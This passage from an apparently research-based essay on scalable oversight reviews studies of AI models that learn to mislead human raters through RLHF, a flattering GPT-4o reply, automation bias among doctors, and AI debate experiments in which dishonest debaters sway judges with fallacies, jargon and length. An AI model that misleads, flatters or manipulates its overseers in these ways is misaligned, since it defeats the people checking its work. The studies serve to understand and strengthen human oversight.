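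These results now need a serious caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model was given only the opening of each story, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was given none of the story. The model being trained usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it, so training could teach the model only to sound right.

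Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training for one of the two reward schemes, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges, the other reward scheme, or the training on programs. They found milder problems in the program training, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers. The length limit could itself have encouraged dense code.

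Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that cutting off long texts is common outside the largest companies. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document.

The finding that people accepted more of these wrong answers still stands, but normal training may not produce such answers. The worrying case for scalable oversight is a system that knows more than the people judging it, but this model knew less than its judges, who could at least read the whole story. When the model and its scorer could both see the evidence, the model did better by answering correctly. This suggests that developers should give raters the evidence, and time to read it, before spending money on training them to resist persuasion.

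The critics accept that optimising for approval can mislead people and has done so. Their example is training on users' reactions, which they distinguish from training on paid raters' judgements. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is a case of training on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a user who told that version they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet", and it replied that this was incredibly powerful. The flattered user might need training to see what is wrong with that reply, though an outsider would not.

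### When experts fall behind

Peer reviewers check other scientists' papers before publication, much as an overseer would check AI research. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 reviews by well-paid experts with AI reviews of the same 124 draft papers. Most of the draft papers' authors who answered a survey had rated their human review as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the instructions given to the experts and once with a specially written prompt and web searches. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which.

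King and Worthington report that the judge ranked the AI review higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, overall and on every topic. Former journal editors who compared a sample of the reviews also preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the human ones. The lower error rate is the most important result for oversight because it depends less on what the judge likes in a review.

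Critics object mainly to the judges. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that AI models think alike, and that editors who have not read a paper as closely as its authors can't tell whether a review addresses what matters most in it. King and Worthington anticipated part of the first objection and, as a check, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also considers the method flawed. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the study a limited demonstration that AI can help improve drafts, and would leave publication decisions to accountable editors.

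Length could also give AI reviews an advantage. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), reviews by a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. The GPT reviews covered more of the points that human reviewers had made, but after an adjustment for length they did about as well as a human. A reviewer who objects to more things can catch more faults without having better judgment. This can't fully explain King and Worthington's result, because a reviewer who objected indiscriminately would make more incorrect claims, and Claude made fewer.

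Authors' opinions are more mixed. Li cites one study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) notes that authors and committee members at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, rated AI reviews above human ones at finding technical errors. But Li reports that the authors there also named weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and wordiness as the AI's main failings. If they are right, human reviewers are now more useful for judging whether a fault matters than for finding it.

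None of these comparisons measures sensitivity, because nobody has a full list of the faults in the papers. King and Worthington's reviewers were also told to help the author revise, not to look for errors. A fairer test of detection would be to plant known errors in papers and count how many each reviewer finds. Li mentions a study of clinical trials that did this, and concedes that spotting errors is a strength of AI.

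In an earlier example from medicine, experts tried to correct AI answers directly. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test that scores answers to health questions on points such as accuracy and completeness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors who wrote answers without AI scored lowest. Doctors who edited answers from September 2024 models improved them, but doctors could not improve answers from April 2025 models.

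The doctors may have found nothing to correct, or they may have fixed some faults and introduced others. The average score doesn't distinguish these possibilities, which call for different training. GPT-4.1, an AI model, did the scoring, but its judgements matched doctors' judgements about as well as doctors' matched one another's.

### Errors in the answer key

In a more recent case, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less without AI, and other physicists considerably longer. The best AI agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3.

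At first the agent seemed to have done worse, because its answers to several more problems differed from the specialists' solutions and the researchers marked them wrong. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. In every one of these cases, the corrected solution agreed with the agent's answer. The specialists were leading experts working on problems they had written themselves, often by adapting calculations from their own papers.

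The specialists could still find their own mistakes once a disagreement between the agent and the answer key gave them a reason to look. Checking a particular step is much easier than doing the whole calculation correctly. But nobody had a reason to recheck answers where the agent and the key agreed, so any error they shared would have gone unnoticed.

The mistakes that remain in such work vary in how much expertise they take to catch. Two weaker models used formulas for five dimensions in a problem about four, an error that Chandra and colleagues say an expert would notice. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler errors, in one problem taking its starting values from a published paper when the question had supplied different ones. A patient reader who knows little physics could catch that by comparing the solution with the question, and a course can teach this kind of checking. Without web access,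 Astra wrongly declared two problems impossible. To be sure this was a mistake, an overseer would have to know how to solve those problems or know someone who did.

If Chandra and colleagues had trained reviewers with their original, faulty answer key, the reviewers would have learned to reject correct work. For difficult subjects, it is safer to build exercises by planting a known error in a solution that a computer or several experts have verified.

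## Learning when not to defer to a machine that is usually right

An overseer who can spot errors must still decide when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. If the machine is usually right, agreeing with it is usually correct, so the exceptions are easy to miss. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define over-reliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or handing it a decision it should not make. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. Both terms describe what people do with a system, not how they feel about it, since someone who distrusts it may still accept its answers to save time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance.

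A course that warns people about AI errors may lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more correct ones. Whether that helps overall depends on how often the AI is right.

### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Suppose an AI system's answers are right with probability a. An overseer reviews every answer, keeps right ones at rate r and corrects wrong ones at rate w. Accuracy after review is

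ar + (1 − a)w

and accuracy without review is a. Review helps only if the wrong answers that the overseer corrects, (1 − a)w, outnumber the right answers that the overseer spoils, a(1 − r). Dividing both by (1 − a) gives the condition

w > a(1 − r)/(1 − a)

The table shows what share of the AI's errors an overseer must correct just to break even.

| AI accuracy | Overseer keeps 95% of right answers | Overseer keeps 99% of right answers |
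|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 3% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% |
| 95% | 95% | 19% |
| 99% | Impossible | 99% |

At 99% accuracy and r = 0.95, the formula gives a break-even correction rate of 495%, so even an overseer who corrected every error would make the results worse. An overseer with that r can't improve the results of any system that is right more than about 95.2% of the time.

An overseer's effect on accuracy depends on both their sensitivity and their response criterion, or how readily they object. Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that an objection switches to the other one. The judge with a d′ of 1.68 who flags 80% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones would lower a system's accuracy from 90% to 80%. If the same judge objected to only 5% of good outputs, they would still catch about 51% of the bad ones and would raise accuracy slightly, to 90.6%. With a system that is 99% accurate,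 this judge would maximize average accuracy by objecting so rarely that they caught about 3% of the errors.

The condition assumes that r and w are fixed, although the errors that remain in a better system are probably harder to catch. It also assumes that an objection replaces the answer at once. If objections only trigger a second check, most of the right answers are kept and r is much higher.

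Most importantly, accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, 99% of them safe, and an overseer blocks half of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. The overseer stops 50 dangerous commands and 495 safe ones, so the share of commands handled correctly falls from 99% to about 94.6%. The review is still worthwhile if a dangerous command does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless interruption. That is easily true of deleting a company's customer records, but not of giving a file a clumsy name.

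Experiments broadly agree with the algebra. *Confirmation Bias* describes Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 studies of people working with AI. The combination typically beat both the people and the AI when the people were better than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### How wrong advice affects experts

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammogram findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column applies the condition above to the results.

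| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | AI accuracy above which their review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong category in more than half of those cases. The limits in the last column are rough because they count a near miss on the scale the same as a large error. The comparison is between right and wrong advice, so we can't tell from it how the radiologists would have done with no advice.

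Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals. The system was a simulation, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. Experience may also protect people better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the rate was 63% both with and without AI. With only 30 such readings per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts.

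An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers that included cancers an AI system had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers unaided, but 39% when they worked with the AI. Teaching readers to question the AI's claims would not obviously help with this, since it made no claim about the cancers it missed.

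Some of what looks like automation bias may have little to do with machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or from a human expert. People also sometimes make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its answer. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 physicians questioned simulated patients. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, the physicians gave the same one 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counting every match as deference would therefore have greatly exaggerated the problem.

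### Citations and stubbornness

Many AI systems now cite sources, partly so that users can check their answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 physicians used such citations. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

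Whether physicians adopted the AI's answer was strongly associated with whether they thought a cited source supported it. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These last two groups are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations at random, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

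These physicians had read the sources, and the study had asked them explicitly whether each contained enough information to support the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the physicians often could not tell a passage that establishes an answer from one that merely concerns the same disease or drug. The display may have made this harder by highlighting sentences relevant to the topic. In other settings, many people don't read the sources at all. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an earlier experiment in which people opened at least one of the linked sources only 22–28% of the time. In their own fact-checking experiment with 208 people, the evidence was one click away on the same screen, and participants named it as the most useful information they had, but they used it less when the AI also supplied a written explanation.

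The counts that Chanda and colleagues report make it possible to work out what happened to all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians who accepted all its answers would have done better than the ones in the study. When the AI was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases (34%). They would have needed to do so in 67 cases (73%) to make up for the 67 right answers they rejected.

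Their most common mistake was sticking with a wrong answer despite good advice, which they did 61 times. They dropped a right answer because of bad advice 17 times. A course that only made them more suspicious of AI would probably have lowered their scores. Yet their own judgment was useful, since their first answers were right on 48 of the AI's 92 errors. If they had settled every disagreement of this kind correctly, they would have scored 94%.

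Other evidence also suggests that experts often rely on AI too little. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, and clumsy prompting may be part of the reason. Medical Economics, a trade publication, reports that about three-quarters of studies find that people distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate. It also reports that this effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

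### Can training help?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

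The physicians who were given the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger still among physicians who saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

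The course clearly did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But as Sánchez points out, everyone in the trial had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they did better than physicians who hadn't. To test that, a trial would need to assign the course at random and report separately how often people kept correct advice and how often they corrected wrong advice.

A 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey came closer to this. Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some had experienced failures of the aid during training, while the others had only heard that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis, though still less than they needed to. This is more useful than general suspicion because checking can reveal whether the machine is right.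 But this is one small study, and the aid gave short, checkable diagnoses. An AI system's long argument would take more effort to verify.

Two years later, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Bahner's result is compatible with this if training reduces the risk without removing it. A reduction may be enough for an overseer, because the condition for useful review usually sets the threshold for w well below 100%.

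A review system's designers can also tell people where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgements of three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the plausible range for the difference is 1.4 to 13.9 points.

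Better habits of attention should not be credited with the whole gain, because a red light also gives the physician new information about the case, namely that the outputs of other models cast doubt on the recommendation. The traffic light is therefore a tool, but it might still be useful for training. Overseers could practise with the lights on and then take a test without them, which would show whether they had learned anything about which recommendations to doubt.

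Dratsch has suggested other safeguards, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study. They include teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Both are sensible, but the mammography experiment didn't test them.

### Answering before seeing the advice

It is easy to teach overseers to reach a judgement before looking at the AI's answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing when the procedure requires it. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the AI's explanations, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

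Busy overseers cannot skip a procedure, but they can abandon a habit without anyone noticing. A habit does, however, work on systems whose designers never thought of it. Either way, a person who answers first does the whole task and loses most of the time the AI would have saved. It may therefore be better to require answering first only for a sample of cases, or for decisions with serious consequences.

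People who answer before seeing the AI's answer must still decide what to do when the two disagree. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study always answered first, yet they gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Because they all followed this sequence, the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Answering first is most useful for finding the cases that deserve a closer look. In 219 decisions in the physicians' study, either the physician or the AI was right at first and the other was wrong. The AI was right in 171 of these, or 78%. A physician who knew only that the AI disagreed should therefore have sided with it, and overruled it only after finding a specific reason, such as a symptom that its diagnosis couldn't explain.

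As an AI improves, a person's disagreement with it becomes weaker evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The person will be wrong while the AI is right on about 30% of questions, and right while the AI is wrong on 0.7%. When only one of them is right, it will be the person about once in 43 cases. Someone who investigates every disagreement will therefore spend nearly all of that time discovering their own mistakes. This could help them learn the subject, but it is a slow way to find the AI's errors.

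### Questioning the AI and researching its claims

In an early study of scalable oversight, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. They thought participants' strategies, such as cross-examining the model and asking it for particular facts, had contributed.

The reanalysis in *Confirmation Bias*, which credited part of this success to participants' own knowledge, found no sign that longer questioning helped. On questions of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They did best when they sent none, perhaps because they answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. People may also ask more about hard questions, which would produce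 the same pattern even if questioning helped. On another task, which used long stories that participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no difference.

To estimate the gain from such knowledge, suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions for certain and defers on the rest, and the model's errors are spread evenly across all the questions. The person adds 7.5 percentage points of accuracy if the model is right 75% of the time, and 0.3 points if it is right 99% of the time.

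Recchia, Mangat and their colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Most participants knew little about these subjects. In both experiments the model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read the model's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Experts who looked at the lists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert, so the result doesn't prove that good research guidance is useless.

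After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of the second group of recruits, although they could earn $15 for each right answer. They had apparently treated evidence for part of the answer as support for all of it. In the paper's Lojban example, the model translates a sentence word by word, and a reader who confirms in a dictionary that one word means "cry" may feel they have checked the whole translation. A better habit would be to start with the step on which the two possible answers differ, and to decide beforehand what finding would prove the model wrong.

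Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied widely. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. With so few people, it is hard to say whether not seeing the AI's answer helped those two or whether they were better researchers.

The preliminary experiment gave its 192 participants instructions for questioning the model, based on strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had described, such as asking for facts before asking for an answer. Each participant then discussed four questions with the model, which was wrong about one of them. Overall, participants got 71% right, compared with 75% for the model alone. They found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, or 37.5%. By the condition above, they needed about 53% to match the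 model, because they also lost roughly 18% of the answers it had right. Every participant had the instructions, so the effect of the instructions is unknown.

In 40 of the 72 successes, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. Neither kind of success would be likely with a model that consistently defended a false claim.

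Before the conversation, half of the participants read two short arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. They did better than the other participants when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was also higher, at 73% compared with 69%, but that difference could be due to chance. The benefit on the model's errors comes from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated. It fits older findings that people weigh evidence more fairly after deliberately considering the other side. An overseer could easily adopt this habit by asking any AI system for the best case against its own answer.

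The habit reduces accuracy when the system is usually right. Participants who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and gave less accurate probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the others.

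## Judging arguments between AI systems

The participants who read an argument for each answer before questioning the model caught more of its errors. Debate is a procedure based on that idea, in which an AI system argues for each answer. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, so the judge must decide whether to believe it.

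### One debate from question to verdict

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a debate about a science-fiction story called "The Cool War". The debaters were people, but AI systems would follow the same steps. Both had read the story. The judge had not, and saw only the passages that the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The question was why a Russian spy, Pashkov, sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater had to argue for the right answer, that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. The other had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

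The judge started at 50% for each answer. The honest debater quoted a passage in which the Cubans, arrested after a cache of arms was found, say that a fat little Russian framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance near the United States. The judge overlooked the mention of arms in the honest debater's quotation, moved to 70% for the wrong answer, and asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov.

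The honest debater pointed out the oversight and quoted a passage in which Pashkov orders a hospital gown in the size "short and fat". This brought the judge's confidence in the right answer to 60%. In the last round, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, which he had taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge had twice asked the dishonest debater for the full conversation about the sale, and the passage this debater finally supplied showed Pashkov pocketing the invoice, which supported the honest debater. The judge ended 99% confident in the right answer. Another judge answered the same question after hearing only a consultant who argued for the wrong answer, and got it wrong.

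The honest debater should have the advantage because both debaters have read the same story. A debater who defends a false answer must avoid all the evidence that the opponent could use against it, whereas an honest debater may need only one passage that the false answer can't explain. A claim that the opponent leaves unanswered is also more likely to be true.

All this assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. That may be false for long, complicated arguments, where an honest debater can be sure there is a mistake but unable to find it. This happened in earlier debates about physics problems, though Michael and colleagues did not find it a significant problem in debates about stories. A refutation also fails if the judge doesn't notice it, as nearly happened here in the first round.

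### Judges with practice and feedback

In Michael and colleagues' study, 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%. GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers, so its results are a poor test of how judges would do against a skilled liar.

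The judges had a lot of help in learning their job. Their score for each debate was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. In the debate about Pashkov, stopping after the first round at 30% would have earned −1.74, apart from the small charge for continuing, while the final 99% earned −0.01. A chart showed judges what they would score if either answer proved right, and a leaderboard ranked them by their average. They learned the right answer after every debate, and the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

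The paper reports no comparison of early and late verdicts, so it is not known whether this made the judges better. They did keep some bad habits. When they were at least 95% confident in a debate, they were right 88% of the time. In 38% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before either debater could respond to the new reasoning. Requiring judges to wait one more round would prevent these early stops without any training.

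Early plans for debate assumed that judges would need training. In the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman proposed training human judges with feedback on whether their answers were correct, and asked whether some of their blind spots might persist despite training. The larger experiments since then have recruited members of the public and given them little or no preparation.

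### Judges who already hold a belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have opinions. The 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones, decided whether specific claims about it were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with scientific sources to cite, and judges could question them over three rounds. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

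| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for mainstream judges but could be due to chance for sceptical ones. Consultancy did the most damage when a judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the false answer. In those cases, only 49% of final verdicts were right. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

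Debate also improved the judges' calibration, though it remained poor. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, in which 507 participants each judged a single question about one of ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. All participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

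Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement after debate is statistically significant but probably overstates debate's effect, because this group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only a little above it. Two other groups also read a debate, before discussing the question with other people or with AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three groups is about 10 points.

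Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. For example, a participant might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because accuracy was almost the same as after debates on the question itself. But the uncertainty in that comparison ranges from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data are about as consistent with no transfer as with full transfer. Even a clear improvement would have shown only that correcting one belief helps people answer questions about related facts, not that they had become better at judging the next debate.

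On questions like these, a person may not be the best judge. In Rahman and colleagues' study, copies of GPT-4o that imitated people's backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, well above the rate for human judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading anything, presumably because it had learned the facts in training. Debate lowered its accuracy to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, but raised GPT-5.2's from 85% to 90%.

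### Do panels judge better?

Carro and colleagues reanalysed their human data as if groups of judges had voted. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time after debate, up from 43.1% before it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy after debate was 65.3%, the best result in the study, up from 45.8% before. The weighted vote beat the simple one by less than three percentage points, too little to establish that weighting helps. It plausibly does, because judges' confidence after a debate somewhat tracked their accuracy. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, although only about 28% of judgements were made with that much confidence.

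Taking a majority vote among judges can raise or lower accuracy. If three judges make independent errors and each is right 58% of the time, their majority is right 62% of the time, but if each is right only 42% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 38%. Voting therefore helps after a debate has convinced most judges of the truth, and makes things worse while most of them hold the same false belief.

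Discussion did not make the human judges more accurate. Those who discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. With two AI systems in the discussion, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Panels of three AI judges, all copies of the same model, did worse when Carro and colleagues required them to reach a consensus, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. When consensus was optional, outnumbered members gave in more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%). Seven-member panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues did not vary the models and backgrounds separately, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. It is also unclear whether either would help a human panel. For now,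 it seems best to collect verdicts independently and then combine them.

### Rhetoric that moves a verdict

A debater who can't win on the evidence may try to persuade people in other ways. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), measured how much this helps. In their study, 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used one of four devices: anchoring the argument to information introduced early on, committing logical fallacies, using needless jargon, or writing at greater length. This was sometimes the honest side and sometimes the dishonest one.

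The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side that would win half the verdicts using plain language would win nearly 59% using the devices. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any single device.

Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had turned none of them the other way. Typical rhetoric would probably sway judges less. But training an AI debater to win would also select for rhetoric that works, over many more attempts. The study included no debates in which both sides used a device, so it can't show whether the effects would cancel out.

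After giving their verdict, participants said whether they had noticed bias and on which side. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the side. These participants chose that side as the winner 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This suggests that training could focus on teaching people to recognise the manipulative devices.

The comparison doesn't show that such a course would work. People who notice rhetoric may be more careful readers, and a short course couldn't teach that care. People were also asked about bias after they gave their verdict, so some may have rejected an argument for other reasons and then found it easier to call it biased. The biased side was sometimes telling the truth, so choosing it less often doesn't necessarily mean being right more often.

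Even on the most hopeful reading, the benefit would be limited. Based on the figures of 48% and 63%, judges chose the biased side about 58.5% of the time overall. If a course doubled the share who noticed from 30% to 60%, and noticing caused the whole difference, that rate would fall to 54%, removing about half of the bias.

### What a course for judges would teach

The experiments suggest several lessons, but the support for each is weak.

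| Lesson | Evidence in its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Look for checkable evidence | Judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, others 46% | Judges chose their own reasons, and physical evidence may point to the culprit in most detective stories |
| Name the fallacy or device | The 33 judges who named it chose the biased side 46% of the time, others 60% | The difference could be chance |
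| Use a checklist or scoring rubric | Liu and colleagues report that these made court judges' decisions more consistent | Consistent decisions can be consistently wrong |
| Correct for speaking order | Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second | The order never varied within a story |
| Wait for another round | A third of wrong verdicts in the 2023 debates followed a hasty stop | Software can enforce this |

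A course could easily teach judges the wrong correction for speaking order. Liu and colleagues used four stories, and the honest side spoke first in two and second in the other two. The apparent advantage for the first speaker would also have appeared if the stories in which the honest side spoke first were easier. Carro and colleagues avoided having debaters speak in turn because earlier work had found an advantage for the second speaker. Judges who learned to make allowances for the first speaker might therefore correct in the wrong direction. Designers can avoid the problem by having both sides submit their arguments at the same time, or by showing each order to half of the judges.

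The most promising lesson is to look for checkable evidence. This fits the way debate is supposed to work, and an invoice settled the debate about Pashkov. Michael and colleagues' review sessions produced practical advice of this kind, mainly for consultancies. Judges learned to ask for the text surrounding a quotation, and to tell the consultant the rival story and ask for evidence against it. Both habits would apply to many subjects, but they only work if the source is available and the judge can understand it.

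Training judges to name fallacies is harder to assess. General lessons about bias change how people answer questions about bias, but the computer course on rational decisions had no effect on how well students judged whether reasons support a claim. Judges also need to know what to do after spotting a fallacy, because a bad argument can be made for a true answer and an honest debater may argue badly.

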